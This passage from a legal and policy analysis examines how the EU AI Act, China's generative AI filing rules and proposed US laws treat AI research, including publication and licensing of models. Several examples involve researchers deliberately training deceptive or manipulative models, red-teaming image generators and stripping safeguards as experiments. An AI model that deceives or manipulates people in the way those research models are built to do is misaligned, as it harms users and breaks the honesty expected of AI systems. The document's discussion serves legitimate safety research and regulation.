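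The Swiss AI Initiative, the research programme behind the model, states that it took the AI Act's transparency obligations into account during development. For version 1.5, the team completed the Commission's template for describing training data. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) names the institute as the provider and gives 14 July 2026 as the date the model was placed on the EU market. Completing the form does not prove that the law required it, since a cautious developer might comply voluntarily.

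The eight-page summary reports 17 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages, along with images and audio. It names the large public datasets and their licences, and links to a complete list. It states that the team used no commercially licensed datasets and no data from users' conversations. It confirms that the team used web crawlers and synthetic data, but doesn't describe either.

The summary also explains how the team dealt with copyright. The developers removed data from websites that had blocked common AI crawlers by January 2025, including copies of those sites going back to 2013. They chose datasets with permissive licences and filtered out personal information. During training, they also excluded about one token in 50 from the prediction task, which makes it harder for the model to memorise and reproduce long passages word for word. The newest training data dates from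 April 2026, but the team does not explain how it handled websites that opted out after January 2025.

The provider is Swiss, so it would normally need a representative in the EU. The summary lists no representative, which is consistent with the open-source exemption. The team also publishes a usage policy, and any restrictions in it must be proportionate safety terms for the exemption to apply.

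The Swiss National AI Institute has not signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary set of commitments that providers can follow to show that they comply with the law. It published its own code of practice document, with a summary of its copyright policy. The European Commission expects providers that have not signed to explain what other means they use to comply, and warns that they may receive more requests for information.

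Nobody appears to have published the cost of this compliance work. CyberInsider's *Switzerland launches Apertus, a public open source AI model built for privacy* reports that Apertus had public funding and used more than 10 million GPU hours in training. At $2.50 per GPU hour, the training would cost about $25 million. Filling in an eight-page form costs little by comparison, but filtering the data required engineering work and left less text to train on. The team had other reasons to filter, including Swiss copyright and data protection law, so not all of this burden is due to the AI Act. A smaller group could reuse the published filtering code but would still have to document its own data.

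### A small classifier with and without a demo

Most research releases are much smaller than Apertus. Suppose a university group studies bias in hiring by training a small classifier to score job applications, then publishes the weights with a paper. The classifier performs one narrow task, so it is not a general-purpose model.

The Act's high-risk rules cover sensitive uses such as recruitment, but they apply to AI systems, and a model is only one component of a system. A research group that publishes model weights may therefore have no provider duties for them under these rules, even if the release is commercial. Wernick and Meding consider this interpretation possible but not certain, because the Act defines a system very broadly. They also warn that uploading a model to certain repositories might turn it into a system.

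Suppose the group adds a web page where anyone can paste in an application and see the score. According to the Act's recitals, adding a component such as a user interface can turn a model into a system. The demo could be a high-risk system if its intended purpose is to select job candidates. From December 2027, the provider of such a system would need to manage its risks throughout its life, document the data and design, and ensure accuracy and cybersecurity. The Act's exemption for openly licensed systems does not cover high-risk ones.

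The group can reduce the risk by stating that the page demonstrates bias and is unsuitable for hiring decisions, since the intended purpose depends largely on what the provider says it is. Wernick and Meding doubt that disclaimers fully protect the group, because providers must also consider foreseeable misuse. Most demos raise fewer problems, such as a page that flags deceptive answers from a chatbot. It has no obvious high-risk use, and an open licence would remove most remaining duties.

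A research group can rely less on the commercial-activity argument for a system than for a model. If the university gave the hiring tool to its own personnel office to screen applicants, it would be putting the system into service and so become its provider, even without any commercial activity.

A demo can also bring a general-purpose model under the Act. If a group keeps the weights private but opens a public chat page in the course of a commercial activity, it has placed the model on the market. It then has all the ordinary duties for general-purpose models, because the open-source relief requires public weights.

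## The EU research exemptions and the "sole purpose" test

Most duties under the AI Act begin when somebody releases a model or system, or first uses a system for its intended purpose. The research exemptions therefore matter mainly to groups that put a system to use themselves, test it on people outside the laboratory, or publish it. The exemptions can apply to companies as well as universities, unlike New York's, which depends on the type of institution.

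### The wording of the exemptions

The Act has two general research exemptions. Article 2(6), the scientific-use exemption, covers finished systems in use for science. Article 2(8), the development-phase exemption, covers work on unfinished systems, including future commercial products. *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026), a legal analysis in npj Digital Medicine, uses these names. The table below follows the articles as they stand after the July 2026 amendment, using the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and adds three recitals.

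| Provision | What it leaves out of the Act | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(6), scientific use | Systems and models, including their output, "specifically developed and put into service" solely for scientific research and development | Both the development and the use must have that sole purpose |
| Article 2(8), development phase | "Any research, testing or development activity" before a system or model is on the market or in service | Testing in real-world conditions stays under the Act |
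| Article 3(63), definition of a GPAI model | Models in use for research, development or prototyping before release | Ends when the developer places the model on the market |
| Recital 25 | Explains the two general exemptions as a way to respect freedom of science | Any other AI system stays under the Act, even if people use it for research |
| Recital 97 | Repeats the carve-out in Article 3(63), but only for models whose sole use is research, development and prototyping | A model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and releases that system or puts it into service |
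| Recital 109 | People who develop or use GPAI models for scientific research need not meet the providers' duties | None stated |

Recital 109 is the most generous provision, since it has no "sole purpose" test and still applies after release. But recitals are not binding. A court can use one to interpret an unclear article, but not to override a clear one. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that Recital 109 would conflict with Article 2(6) if anyone treated it as a separate exemption. The Act does not define "commercial activity", so the recital could still help a university argue that publishing a model with a paper is not one.

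In their position paper *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2026), Alina Wernick and Kristof Meding doubt that the general exemptions cover general-purpose models. The exemptions mention only "AI models", and general-purpose models have their own carve-out. This doubt seems overstated, because Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as a kind of AI model. A bigger difficulty is that developers can put only systems into service, so a model on its own cannot meet the literal terms of the scientific-use exemption. This rarely matters, because the developer of a standalone general-purpose model becomes a provider only by releasing it.

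The legal scholar Michèle Finck doubts that the development-phase exemption in Article 2(8) adds anything to the Act. Providers' duties start with release or first use, so an experiment on an unreleased system would normally fall outside the Act anyway. Pistillo likewise describes Article 2(8) as consistent with the Act's general scope rather than an exception to it. The exemption may still matter for prohibited practices, because the Act bans the use of certain systems as well as their release. Without Article 2(8), a laboratory could break the law by testing a prohibited system that it had built and never released.

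### What "sole purpose" requires

The scientific-use exemption applies only if the developer built the system solely for scientific research and whoever puts it into service does so solely for that purpose. Meszaros and colleagues apply these conditions to medical examples. A university that builds a tool to analyse cancer images, and never uses it to diagnose anyone, is exempt. A hospital research unit that puts its own diagnostic tool into routine care is not exempt. A university that buys a company's diagnostic system is also not exempt, even if it uses the system only for research, because the company built it as a product. Recital 25 supports that result.

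They find it unclear whether the exemption covers a melanoma-detection system that its developers first intend for patients but finish purely for research. Read literally, the exemption does not cover it, because the system did not have a scientific purpose throughout its development. That would be an odd result, since the change of plan made the system less likely to affect any patient.

Safety researchers often face a similar problem because they study models that companies built as products. A group that tests a commercial chatbot through an ordinary account cannot claim the scientific-use exemption for that chatbot. The consequences are mild because the company remains the provider, and the research group is at most a "deployer", the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. Deployers have far fewer duties than providers, and the heavier ones concern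 high-risk uses. They also have a general duty to take measures that support their staff's understanding of AI.

In an in-house alignment experiment, a group might fine-tune an open-weight model to deceive, study it on its own machines and publish only a paper. The original developer built the model as a product, but the group made the deceptive version solely for science. Pistillo notes that the words "AI systems or AI models" leave open whether it is enough for either the model or the surrounding system to be purpose-built. The group does not need to resolve this, because it has released nothing and the development-phase exemption therefore covers its training and tests. If an authority decided that running the experiment counted as putting a system into service, the group could rely on the scientific-use exemption, because it made its version only for research.

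The exemptions protect a joint project with a company less securely. Suppose a university and a chatbot company train a model that deceives users less often, and the company hopes to sell it. The model then has a commercial purpose as well as a scientific one, so the scientific-use exemption does not apply. The development-phase exemption protects both partners until one of them releases the model or puts a system based on it into service. If the company releases the model under its own name, the company becomes the provider.

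The university's main risk is publishing too early. Wernick and Meding warn that publishing research artefacts (models, code and data) could make the Act apply to the whole development project before the partners are ready to comply. The university could reduce this risk by training a separate model only for the paper and keeping the future product out of the release. It would still have to consider whether releasing that model made it a provider.

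Many researchers cannot avoid such partnerships. Meszaros and colleagues report that some funders require a company partner even when the research has no clear practical application at the start. They also ask whether a system built for research loses its exemption retroactively if it later proves commercially valuable. Recital 25 suggests that the system does not, because the recital requires compliance when a system reaches the market or enters service as a result of research. The provider would still need to document how it trained the system. Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, consider it practically impossible to check a trained model's compliance back to its origin. A group that keeps records of its data and training from the start would have much less to reconstruct.

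Bizzaro and Napolitano also criticise the exemptions for relying on an outdated division between commercial and noncommercial research. This criticism applies to the scientific-use exemption, which a commercial purpose can rule out, but not to the development-phase exemption, which protects universities and companies working on products equally.

### Models used inside AI companies

Companies often use a new model internally before they release it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it publicly, according to Pistillo, who wrote the memorandum for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Whether the Act covers such internal use affects how soon a company must assess and document its strongest models, and determines how much of its own research is exempt.

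Pistillo argues that the Act covers most internal use. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the developer's own use in the EU, so a company puts an internal coding agent into service when it gives the agent to staff in an EU office. Recital 97 also treats a general-purpose model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An internal model needs tools and permissions to do much useful work, so it is usually part of a system. The scientific-use exemption would then be the main way to keep internal use outside the Act.

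This argument relies heavily on a recital, and Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes the question as open. The same recital has an exclusion for purely internal processes, but it does not cover models with systemic risk, so it would not help companies with their most capable models.

The Act does not define scientific research, although Recital 25 distinguishes it from "product-oriented" research. Pistillo looks for a definition in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which defines scientific research and development as experimentation, analysis or research under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. REACH has a separate category for work related to product development. Pistillo draws two tests from this, one based on the scale of the research and one on its purpose.

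Under both tests, Pistillo would treat models trained for interpretability research as scientific, along with "model organisms", which are deliberately flawed research models. Training methods that patch vulnerabilities in current AI systems would be product-oriented, as would ways of using GPUs more efficiently.

The scale test is hard to apply to AI because there is no obvious equivalent of a tonne, and some pure science is done on an enormous scale. Pistillo acknowledges this, citing the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, describes scientific research without any size limit and includes applied and privately funded work.

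The purpose test works better, but it treats some safety research differently from the rest. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests more reliably, for example, both reduces harm and improves a product. On Pistillo's reading, the scientific-use exemption would readily cover a company team that creates a deceptive model to study it. A team that uses the findings to fix the company's chatbot would have only the development-phase exemption, which ends when the fixed version goes into use.

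Liane Colonna, another legal scholar, raised the opposite worry in a 2023 chapter, asking in its title whether the exemption was "a mechanism for regulatory arbitrage". Companies might avoid their obligations by describing product development as research. Meszaros and colleagues give hypothetical examples. A developer could split a diagnostic product into several systems and submit only the image-processing part for approved real-world testing, while officially keeping the diagnostic parts in the laboratory. Or it could claim to be running a simulation while feeding in live data.

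The development-phase exemption only delays the rules for companies, because it ends when they release the product or put it into service. Internal use is a more serious loophole, because a company could run a powerful research agent for months and describe the work as scientific research. Pistillo's narrow reading would close much of that loophole, since an agent that helps build the next product has more than a scientific purpose. That reading would not exclude companies altogether. Meszaros and colleagues treat an organisation's public or private status as only an indication, and consider it decisive whether the purpose is exclusively scientific.

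### User studies and real-world testing

The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. The development-phase exemption does not cover real-world testing. The developer of a high-risk system must, among other conditions, have a testing plan, approval from the authorities and participants' informed consent, or it can test in a regulatory sandbox, a controlled programme that an authority supervises.

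Meszaros and colleagues note that the Act does not define "real-world conditions" separately. Their hardest case is a diagnostic system that runs silently in a hospital, recording consultations and sending the data to a laboratory without showing doctors any results. They think this may still be real-world testing, because the system is performing its intended task. If the developers were checking only the hardware or the data connection, the work could remain in the development phase.

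Suppose a university invites 500 members of the public to chat with a model from home, to see whether warnings stop them from trusting false answers. If the university built the system solely for this study, it can rely on the scientific-use exemption, which does not exclude real-world testing. It loses the exemption if it also plans to turn the chatbot into a product. Under Recital 25, even exempt researchers should follow recognised ethical standards and other EU law, so the university would still need to protect participants' data.

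Many groups would run such a study by putting their own interface on a company's model, so only the system, not the model, would be purpose-built for science. Pistillo's question about the word "or" therefore matters in practice, especially if the study hides from participants that they are talking to a machine. Mayer Brown explains that since August 2026, providers have had to design chatbots so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. An experiment in which people believe they are debating a human would conflict with that duty if no exemption applied.

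A study that influences decisions about people outside the research is harder to defend. If a university's experimental hiring classifier scores real applicants and an employer's recruiters see the scores, the system is being used for more than scientific work. Hiding the scores from recruiters would reduce the risk to applicants, but the study might still count as real-world testing under the reasoning that Meszaros and colleagues apply to the silent hospital system.

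### Research on manipulative systems

Article 5 prohibits some AI practices, with fines of up to €35 million. One ban covers releasing, putting into service or using a system that employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the system materially distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

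A group that builds a manipulative chatbot and tests it on simulated users is unlikely to break the ban, because the experiment does not harm anyone. A study in which the chatbot persuades informed volunteers to choose the worse of two small prizes is also unlikely to cause significant harm. If researchers tried to persuade people with gambling problems to bet their own money, significant harm would be likely, and the researchers would have to rely on the scientific-use exemption.

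How far that exemption covers prohibited systems is disputed. On its plain wording, Article 2(6) takes qualifying systems out of the whole Act, including the prohibitions in Article 5. Wernick and Meding favour a narrow interpretation because they think legislators put health, safety and fundamental rights ahead of innovation when drafting the prohibitions. They see very little room for research on prohibited systems beyond examining them. Their argument is a reason to check strictly that a system's purpose really is scientific, but a weaker reason to deny the exemption to a system that passes the check, since Article 2(6) makes no exception for prohibited practices.

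Wernick and Meding also warn that a laboratory could be liable as a deployer if it studies a prohibited system that someone else developed. This warning is better founded, because the original developer did not build the system solely for science and the scientific-use exemption therefore probably would not apply. The laboratory would have to keep its work outside the terms of the ban, for instance by testing only on simulated users.

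Two prohibitions that began to apply on 2 December 2026 create a problem for people who red-team image generators. They cover realistic intimate images of identifiable people made without their consent, and child sexual abuse material. A user breaks these bans only by using a system for the purpose of generating such material, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms that accidental generation does not count. But a red-teamer who deliberately tries to make a model produce a prohibited image may have that purpose.

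A tester can avoid the ban on intimate images by depicting consenting adults or people who do not exist. For child sexual abuse material, the Act makes an exception only where national law provides a defence. Most outside groups would therefore need legal advice before directly testing the safeguard against such material, even though it is one of the most important on an image model.

### Whether publication ends the exemption

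Wernick and Meding argue that researchers can lose the exemptions by following the normal publication practices of their field. Their argument has five premises:

1. Some researchers work on AI that the Act regulates, such as general-purpose models, recruitment tools and facial recognition.
2. A provider's duties begin when it places a model or system on the market or puts a system into service, even for free.
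3. Uploading a model or demo to a site such as GitHub or Hugging Face can count as making it available on the EU market.
4. The scientific-use exemption covers putting a system into service but not placing it on the market, and the other research exemptions end at that point.
5. Leading machine-learning conferences encourage authors to publish their models and code.

The first two premises are sound, although many papers concern models too narrow or low-risk to trigger significant duties. The third depends on whether an upload is a commercial activity. On the fifth, Wernick and Meding overstate the point by concluding that conferences require publication, since they earlier describe NeurIPS as encouraging it. Authors do face pressure both to publish and to comply with the AI Act, because the ethics rules of ICML, another leading conference, require compliance.

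The fourth premise is the most important. It is clearly true of the development-phase exemption and the carve-out in Article 3(63), both of which end when the developer places the model on the market. They end then whether or not publication is part of research, a question Wernick and Meding discuss using the Oxford dictionary's definition of research as systematic investigation.

Their reading of the scientific-use exemption is more doubtful. Article 2(6) exempts a type of system from the Act, rather than particular actions. Meszaros and colleagues therefore treat a system as exempt if its developers built it and placed it on the market solely for research. On that reading, a group that releases a system loses the exemption only if the release shows that the system has another purpose.

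An unrestricted release may show this. Hacker, Engel and Mauer argued in 2023, in a passage that Pistillo quotes, that a public release probably does not have science as its "sole purpose". A research-only licence would support the group's claim to the exemption, but the group would lose the open-source relief for a general-purpose model.

Wernick and Meding make a good case that an openly licensed general-purpose model such as Apertus falls outside the research exemptions. Their case is weaker for a small model that a group publishes once, under a research licence, so that others can check a result.

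One objection they consider is that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of science, so the Act should not affect publication unless it explicitly says so. They reply that legislators already protected this freedom by writing the exemptions, which do not cover publication. This reply is incomplete because EU courts interpret unclear legislation in line with the Charter where they can, and both "commercial activity" and "sole purpose" are unclear. Freedom of science is a good reason to choose the reading that leaves academic publication alone, but it cannot remove a clear limit such as the one on real-world testing.

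Another objection is that the Act is product-safety law, which regulates finished industrial products rather than research results. Wernick and Meding again point to the Act's protection of fundamental rights, and add that it may be impossible to decide when an AI system is finished, since the Act's definition allows for systems that adapt after deployment. They are right that the Act goes beyond ordinary product safety, but many systems do not adapt after release, and the weights in a published file do not change by themselves. The Act also took the concept of "placing on the market" from product law, which supports excluding a one-off research upload, but not regular releases.

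Another objection is that the law should restrict some research models because they are too dangerous to publish. Wernick and Meding accept the concern but argue that the Act addresses it badly, because it gives scientists duties meant for manufacturers. The exemptions do not distinguish between harmless and dangerous releases, so a group that publishes a model for translating Latin could lose the same exemption as one that publishes a highly persuasive chatbot.

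Wernick and Meding estimate that the chance of the Act influencing research could be above 50%. They base this on the GDPR, whose difficulties for biomedical research, cancer research and data science emerged only gradually. Well after the GDPR's adoption, only about a sixth of doctors in one Irish teaching hospital described themselves as very familiar with it. Bizzaro and Napolitano also compare the two laws, and describe the GDPR's research exemptions as "more formalistic than effective".

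The estimate is plausible mainly because "influence" requires so little that the Apertus team's compliance work already qualifies. The GDPR is a weaker guide to the size of the effect, because it governs personal data throughout a study, whereas the AI Act mostly affects research at release or first use. Wernick and Meding consider research organisations an unlikely enforcement priority, so they expect most of the harm to come from excessive caution about publishing.

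### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and the EU has signed it. Article 3(3) excludes research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Like Article 2(8) of the AI Act, this exemption depends on the stage of the work and has no "sole purpose" test, so a company developing a product can rely on it as easily as a university. But the convention has no equivalent of the AI Act's scientific-use exemption, so it covers a system that is available for use even if people use it only for science. Publication probably also ends the exemption more clearly than under the AI Act, because the convention's test is whether a system is available, not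 whether its supply is commercial.

The AI Act's exemption depends on whether a test takes place in real-world conditions, while the convention's depends on the test's possible effects. A harmless field study could therefore remain exempt under the convention, while a laboratory experiment that threatened participants' rights could lose the exemption. The convention places obligations on states, so it would affect researchers through the laws that states use to implement it.

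### The July 2026 amendment and the promised guidance

The July 2026 amendment did not change the research exemptions. The wording of Articles 2(6), 2(8) and 3(63) is unchanged in Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act.

A new Article 4a could help with research on bias. It allows providers and deployers of all kinds of AI to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health data, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. A group whose system is exempt under Article 2(6) probably cannot use this permission, because the Act does not apply to that system. It would have to rely on the GDPR's provisions for research.

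The European Commission's late 2025 proposal for the amendment recognised the need for guidelines on applying the research exemptions. In *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission said it would prioritise these guidelines, particularly for pre-clinical research and the development of medicines and medical devices. Interoperable Europe's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act through clear guidance* (2026) reported the request for clarification on 30 January 2026, along with the guidance planned for that year.

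The guidance does not appear to have come out by the end of July. Mayer Brown's survey of 30 July covers guidelines on high-risk classification, general-purpose models and transparency, but none on the research exemptions. Guidance written mainly for medical research might also not answer the questions that matter most to safety researchers. Wernick and Meding want the Commission to explain how models differ from systems, when academic publication makes the Act apply, whether research-only licences and disclaimers are effective, and how far researchers may study prohibited systems.

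They also propose that research institutions with duties under the Act receive the same concessions as small and medium-sized companies. In July, legislators extended those concessions to somewhat larger firms, known as small mid-caps, but not to universities.

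## Licences and prior approval for training or release

A group willing to meet the AI Act's duties can train and publish a general-purpose model without anyone's permission. A licensing requirement, by contrast, makes an activity unlawful until an authority approves it, so a research group with money, chips and staff ready could still be unable to start.

### Licences, notifications and filings

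One way to tell a licence from a milder rule is to ask what happens if the authority never replies.

| Form of rule | What the developer must do | If the authority stays silent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Get permission before starting | The developer must wait | US export licences for advanced chips |
| Notification | Tell the authority about the activity | The developer may carry on | EU notice for a model expected to exceed 10^25 operations |
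| Registration or filing | Put its details on an official record | The developer may carry on once it has filed | New York and Illinois disclosure statements |
| After-the-fact duty | Follow the rules and report problems | Silence makes no difference | Incident reports in all three states |

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the laws in California, New York and Illinois require a licence to train a model. The European Commission cannot refuse a notification about a large training run, although it can later order the provider to withdraw the model.

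The AI Act comes closest to licensing in its rules for high-risk systems. Some of these systems, such as AI in certain medical devices, need a certificate from an independent body before sale. Researchers are more likely to need approval for real-world tests than a certificate, but a test counts as approved if the regulator doesn't respond within 30 days, unless national law rules that out.

The closest thing to a licence in the state laws is the disclosure statement that large frontier developers must keep on file in New York and Illinois, but neither state has to judge the model safe first.

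### China's filing system

China's main control on generative AI is a filing requirement that works much like a licence. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. Officials review the documents and test the model before adding it to the public list. A company that launches without filing risks an order to suspend the service.

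A Chinese technical document from 2024 describes the assessment. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The first group of risks the document lists is content that violates "core socialist values", so the system controls political speech as well as physical danger.

The Measures do not apply to companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A university laboratory in Beijing can therefore train a deceptive model of any size without filing. The laboratory loses the exemption if it opens a public chat page or API. The Measures do not mention publishing weights, so it is less clear whether uploading them counts as offering a service. The 2024 document also directed providers who build on another organisation's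 foundation model to use one on file with the authorities. Other researchers could study an unfiled academic model, but a company could not readily turn it into a public chatbot.

The exemption depends on whether a service is offered to the public, so it treats a company's internal research the same as a university's. It covers experiments, but also powerful models that a company uses only internally.

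### Voluntary access and compulsory evaluation in the United States

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), requires agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing or preclearance for developing, publishing or releasing models, although Congress could still pass a licensing law.

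The order does not mention universities or nonprofits, but it could affect them when developers and the government jointly choose trusted partners for early access. The stated aims are secure innovation and better cybersecurity for critical infrastructure, so a university security laboratory would fit more easily than a group studying deception. Agencies may also share their test results with researchers "as appropriate", although the tests are classified and many academics lack security clearance.

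US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September of that year. The bill would cover anyone who develops a system trained with more than 10^26 operations for use in interstate or foreign commerce. Developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Nobody could deploy a covered system without meeting these duties, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day.

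The bill would not create a full licence, because the developer would not have to pass a test. It would not forbid training either. However, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, including recommendations on licensing. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI, welcomes the bill as a foundation for effective governance and reports only "a handful of small issues".

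The bill has no exemption for universities or nonprofits and no revenue test. A nonprofit with an annual budget of $30 million would owe its entire budget after a month of violations. "Deploy" includes open-source release and any other access outside the developer's custody, so sending weights to a second laboratory to check a result would count as deployment. California and New York make an exception for access given mainly for evaluation.

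The bill also covers anyone who "substantially modifies" a system above the threshold, even if they used fewer than 10^26 operations themselves. A nonprofit that downloaded such a model and removed its safeguards as an experiment could therefore have duties that it would not have under California or New York law. The nonprofit could argue that a model for internal experiments is not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", but this would be harder to argue if it shared the weights across state lines.

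The bill has made little progress. The latest action listed on LegisLetter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938*, is the bill's referral to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### Amodei's proposals

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It has five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a limit on AI improving itself, and control over the pace of progress. He opposes a general pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable.

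*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes rules under which companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models for dangers such as loss of control and help with biological weapons. After a defined administrative process, the government could block a release, an internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

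Amodei also suggested a waiting period during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to help build the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) puts the period at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic already waits 14 days voluntarily. The restriction applies to the company's use of the model, so outside groups could test it during the wait if they had access. The line between permitted and restricted uses would be hardest to draw for alignment work that also makes models more capable, such as better methods of training them to follow instructions.

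Michael Parekh, who writes a newsletter on AI, described two of the elements together as close to "a license to train". In *AI*, Parekh (2026) explains that an agency could stop a training run if it judged the model too capable for its safeguards, even without an imminent danger. Amodei prefers such capability thresholds to a cap on compute because they reward companies for making models safer. Still, a power to block runs differs from a rule that every run needs permission, because training is lawful until the agency acts. Congress would have to choose between the two when it wrote the law.

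The proposals are for frontier AI companies. Anthropic's June 2026 framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, sets numerical thresholds for a similar group. Its rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and only if the company earned over $500 million in AI-related revenue or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. Unlike the revenue test in the state laws, this one would exclude Harvard's tuition and grants because it counts only AI-related revenue. If Congress adopted these conditions, hardly any university or nonprofit would be covered as a developer.

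If the law required outside testers to be licensed, a nonprofit evaluator would have to qualify before it could do the official tests. A licence could give it better access to models than it has now, but companies might become less willing to let unlicensed groups test them. If the government blocked a model's release, outside researchers would lose access to it unless the law made an exception for them.

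A federal law of this kind would not necessarily replace state rules. Amodei argued that federal law should mainly be a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). New York could keep its academic exemption, but the exemption would not excuse a university from the federal law.

### The charge of regulatory capture

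David Sacks, who had also objected to the compliance costs of Anthropic's 10^25 threshold, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leading firms shape regulation to suit themselves. VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that these fixed costs would be unworkable for the many businesses that build small custom models.

Sacks made a similar charge in August, accusing Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. Amodei replied that month that Anthropic tries "very hard" to slow down frontier companies while helping smaller competitors, Fortune (2026) reported, and pointed to exemptions based on revenue or training cost. In a post archived by The Code, an AI newsletter, Amodei added that limiting only the best models hurts the leading companies' business and helps challengers, including developers of open-weight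 models. Amodei thinks AI tends to concentrate power anyway, because powerful models need so much computing.

The reply works for small firms as long as the exemptions stay in the law. A business with modest revenue that fine-tunes a model would have nothing to comply with under Anthropic's June framework. The reply works less well for a challenger that is about to catch up, which would take on compliance costs just as it started to compete with companies that already had compliance departments. Sacks's point about fixed costs would apply even more strongly to a university, which has no customers to pass them on to. But his point is a reason to exempt small organisations or charge them less, not to exempt the largest companies from approval.

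### Whether researchers should be exempt

The simplest argument for exempting universities from licensing is that their models are small. Licensing a Pythia-sized model would create a lot of paperwork and barely improve safety. This is a good reason to set a high threshold but a weak one for exempting universities above it, because a group would need the exemption only for a training run that legislators considered large enough to license.

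The public benefit of independent research is a stronger reason. If only companies could afford the licensing process, only they could run experiments that require control over a large model's entire training. Few academic groups have the lawyers and security engineers that an application might require. But a group that cannot afford to protect its weights is also poorly suited to train a dangerous model without supervision.

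The main objection to an exemption is that a dangerous model is dangerous whoever trains it. Amodei argued that rules should be compulsory because one company's defection is enough to put the public at risk. The same could be true of one laboratory. Good intentions would not help if somebody stole the weights. According to Stanton, Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January, partly to improve the security of its weights. University networks are usually more open than a company's, with students and visitors coming and going.

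The danger from a stolen model depends on what the thief could get elsewhere. Stealing a general language model weaker than those already free to download would add little danger. Stealing a biological model trained on viruses that infect humans could be much worse, even if it took far less compute to train. The case for exempting researchers is therefore good for ordinary models behind the frontier but poor for models with unusual dangerous capabilities.

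Companies could also abuse an exemption by paying a university to train a model and then taking the model over, which New York's original RAISE Act tried to prevent. Legislators could end the exemption when the model leaves the laboratory or enters a product. China's rule partly does this, but companies can use its exemption too, so it would not address the internal models that worry Amodei.

A light licence is an alternative to fully exempting AI research. American universities need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to run a research reactor, but the Atomic Energy Act requires the commission to impose only the minimum regulation needed for safety and security. A similar licence for AI research could focus on security and leave out duties designed for products. This seems better than a blanket exemption for training runs near the frontier, provided the regulator decides on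 applications quickly.

### A nonprofit above the licensing line

Suppose a nonprofit has free use of 4,096 H100s for six months. It wants to train two models, each with 100 billion parameters, on 20 trillion tokens. One model's data would include deceptive answers, and the researchers would test whether interpretability methods could tell the models apart. By the usual formula, each run takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations. At 40% of the chips' rated speed, each run would last about 85 days, or 170 for both.

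None of the rules above would make the nonprofit wait for approval. If it kept both models in its laboratory, it would not become a provider under the AI Act, and it would be exempt in China because it offered no public service. Each training run is about an eighth of the threshold of 10^26 operations in the state laws and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The models would exceed the lower compute threshold in Anthropic's June framework, but the nonprofit's revenue and spending would both be too low for it to be covered.

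Suppose Congress required a licence for every run above 10^25 operations, with no exemption, and each application took 60 days. If the nonprofit could apply only once it had the chips, it would have time to finish only one of the two models the experiment needs. The idle chip time would be worth about $15 million, at $2.50 per chip per hour.

The test for granting the licence could be a bigger obstacle than the delay. If the regulator required evidence that the model would behave safely, it would have to refuse the licence, because the researchers intend one of the models to be deceptive. For a research licence, the regulator would instead have to assess who can access the weights, whether the model can connect to the internet, what dangerous data it will learn from, and when the group will delete it.

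The nonprofit could avoid the licence by cutting each model to 80 billion parameters. Each training run would then take 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold, and the risk would be nearly the same. Fine-tuning an existing model would be cheaper still, but it would not show what happens when deceptive data is present from the start of training.

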